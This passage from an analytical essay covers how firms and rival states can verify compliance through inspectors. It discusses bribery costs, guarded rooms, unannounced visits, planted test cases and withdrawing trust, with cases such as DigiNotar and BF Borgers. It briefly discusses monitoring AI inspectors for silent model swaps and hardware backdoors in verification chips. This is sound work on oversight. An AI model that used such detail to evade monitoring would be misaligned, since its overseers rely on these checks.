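At $10 million a unit, the joint gain is $200 million and an extra inspector is worth $6.5 million to the firms, so they should use a panel of five. The five should have different owners, use different methods and commit to their votes before anyone reveals one. They should read B's files on machines in a guarded room that no copy can leave. Each institution then reaches its own verdict and signs it outside the room, so a compromised chip in the room might expose B's policy but couldn't turn a fail into a pass. The work would resemble the second level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which takes months and includes partial access to the system's internals, extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring.

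B would now pay up to $150 million for a pass. Twelve monthly instalments would reduce this to at most $12.5 million for each month's pass, which B would have to divide among three institutions. Each institution should refuse its share if it stands to lose more than about $22 million. If each stands to lose $50 million, the arrangement supports a joint gain of up to about $450 million.

The institutions' employees are much cheaper to bribe. Two people at each of three institutions, each with $500,000 to lose, would together accept any offer of $570,000 or more, and B can offer $12.5 million a month. The panel can hide the names of the staff who examine B, and a $2.5 million reward for proof of an offer would exceed an equal share of the bribe. This still assumes that B can't find and win over the right six people before one of them reports the offer.

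### A deal between agents of rival states

Suppose two rival states' agents pool reports of faults in their power-grid software, and each state promises not to use the other's reports to plan an attack. Neither state will accept an institution under the other's influence, and neither can rely on a court to enforce a bond. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation isn't possible today. At the scale of large language models, Xia and colleagues don't consider any current verification method strong enough for high-stakes autonomous operations.

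Several proposals try to make the hardware acceptable to both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that parties who distrust a chip vendor might revoke its keys and give a chosen verifier the power to approve software. That would limit what the vendor could do later, but wouldn't remove a backdoor already in the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a data centre both sides trust might take years of collaboration, because they would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain had planted a weakness. But it says several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure.

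The states can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for less. The pooled reports would stay in a jointly guarded room, and only short repair notices in a fixed format would leave it. As in Cankaya's design, three separate computers would check every notice, and it would leave only if all three agreed. A slow, simple processor can do that check, and no AI has to judge whether a use of the reports is peaceful. The states would still have to assume that no hidden fault affects all three computers and that the notices don't reveal a weakness worth attacking.

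Without a court, the main penalty for a breach is the end of the deal. If the payoffs in the original table are monthly, a state that breaks its promise gains an extra 5 that month. If it has a 19% chance of discovery, it also risks losing 10 for each remaining month. Keeping the promise is then the better choice only if at least three months remain, since 0.19 × 10 × 3 = 5.7, which exceeds 5. The states should therefore leave the end date open.

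The states should also limit what they share each month so that either could withstand its misuse. A state that could absorb a loss of $1 billion (20 units) should accept a monthly joint gain of at most the same amount. Any report that could let an enemy shut down the whole grid if leaked should stay out of the deal. Nobody has built such a room, so for now the states should pool only reports that would do little harm if leaked.

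### Watching the policies and the inspector

A pass becomes less reliable with time. If there is a 1% chance each week that B makes an undeclared change that breaks the promise, the chance that it has done so is 4% after four weeks and 41% after a year. This is a good reason for passes to expire after thirty days. Renewal can take less work than the first inspection, because the inspector can concentrate on the parts whose fingerprints have changed and check for new copies of the reports.

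B can hide a breach before a scheduled visit, so some visits should be unannounced. If there is a 25% chance each month of a visit that would find a breach, a six-month breach goes undetected with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%. The firms should choose the dates using a random number that both help generate, and tell the inspector only on the morning of the visit.

The firms also need to monitor the inspector. Each month, they can have someone slip five policies with known breaches into its ordinary work. Suppose a sound inspector passes 5% of them and one that has gone wrong passes half. If two or more passes in a month trigger an alarm, a sound inspector sets it off about once every four years. The bad one has an 81% chance of setting it off in the first month and a 96% chance within two months. Some of the planted policies should carry B's name, as in the swap test for bias.

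If the inspector is an AI, its operator might replace the model with a cheaper one between inspections. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists checks that take little compute, such as fingerprints of a model's internal activity, and give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Such a check would be good enough for routine monitoring, and the firms could follow any alarm with full attestation.

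Paperwork can also reveal that an inspector is not doing its job properly. According to the SEC, staff at BF Borgers copied documents from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. Bloomberg Law's *End of Trump Media's Auditor Jolts Hundreds of Other Companies* (2024) describes the firm churning out audits to keep up with a surge of new clients. A should therefore worry if an inspector's workload rises suddenly without a matching rise in staff.

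In a more recent case, still unproven, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating audit reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they said 493 of the 494 security reports they examined were nearly identical. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. The pump firms should compare the inspector's reasons across clients where they can, and agree in the contract who pays if a pass turns out to be worthless.

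### Withdrawing trust from an inspector

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates, which browsers use to confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right website. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes a break-in there that they investigated for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. It had missed one for google.com, which became public on 28 August, 40 days after the discovery. By then, attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

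The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure that they had found them all. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, and the logs were on the same servers, so a clean log couldn't rule out false certificates. A false certificate might also look identical to a real one. The rules therefore required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected servers, including those of honest customers. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company, which went bankrupt, for not reporting the attack immediately.

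The pump firms should keep the record of verdicts somewhere the inspector can't alter it. If someone then breaks into the inspector, the firms can at least tell which passes it recorded before the break-in. They should also require the inspector to report any intrusion within a day, even if it believes it has repaired the damage.

Google withdrew its trust in another certificate company, Entrust, more gradually. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. It announced that the Chrome browser would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but still accept earlier ones. Chrome dates a certificate by signed timestamps from outside logs, which makes backdating harder. Google announced the same method for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), with a cut-off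 of 31 July 2025.

A cut-off date is suitable when an inspector has become careless. With thirty-day passes, the last old pass expires within a month. If somebody may have forged verdicts, as at DigiNotar, the firms should cancel every pass at once.

A and B also need a replacement inspector ready. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) told BF Borgers's clients to hire a new auditor, who would have to re-audit every year shown in a new annual report, though earlier filings didn't automatically need correcting. Hundreds of companies had to look for auditors at the same time. A and B can avoid such a search by naming a standby inspector before they sign.

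When a warning sign appears, either firm should be able to close the gate on both sets of reports at once, without having to prove anything. Suppose the deal lasts a year and half of firms cheat. If the inspector is sound, a week's pause costs A about $620 in expected gain. If the inspector has started passing everything, continuing costs A about $1,500 a week. A should therefore pause if it thinks the chance that the inspector is passing everything is above about 29%.

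During the pause, each firm sends the standby inspector its current policy and the files behind its last pass, which the inspector can match against the recorded fingerprints. If both current policies pass, the gate reopens. If B's policy fails, or its old files show a breach, A ends the deal and claims against B and the first inspector's bond.

A can't take back the reports that B has read. Reid and colleagues point out that once data has crossed to another organisation, the sender can't reverse the transfer alone and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or the law. They recommend that agreements name the arbitrators and the standard of evidence in advance. The pump firms should also require both sides to preserve their logs from the moment either one closes the gate, because B could otherwise delete the evidence while the standby inspector is still reading its files.
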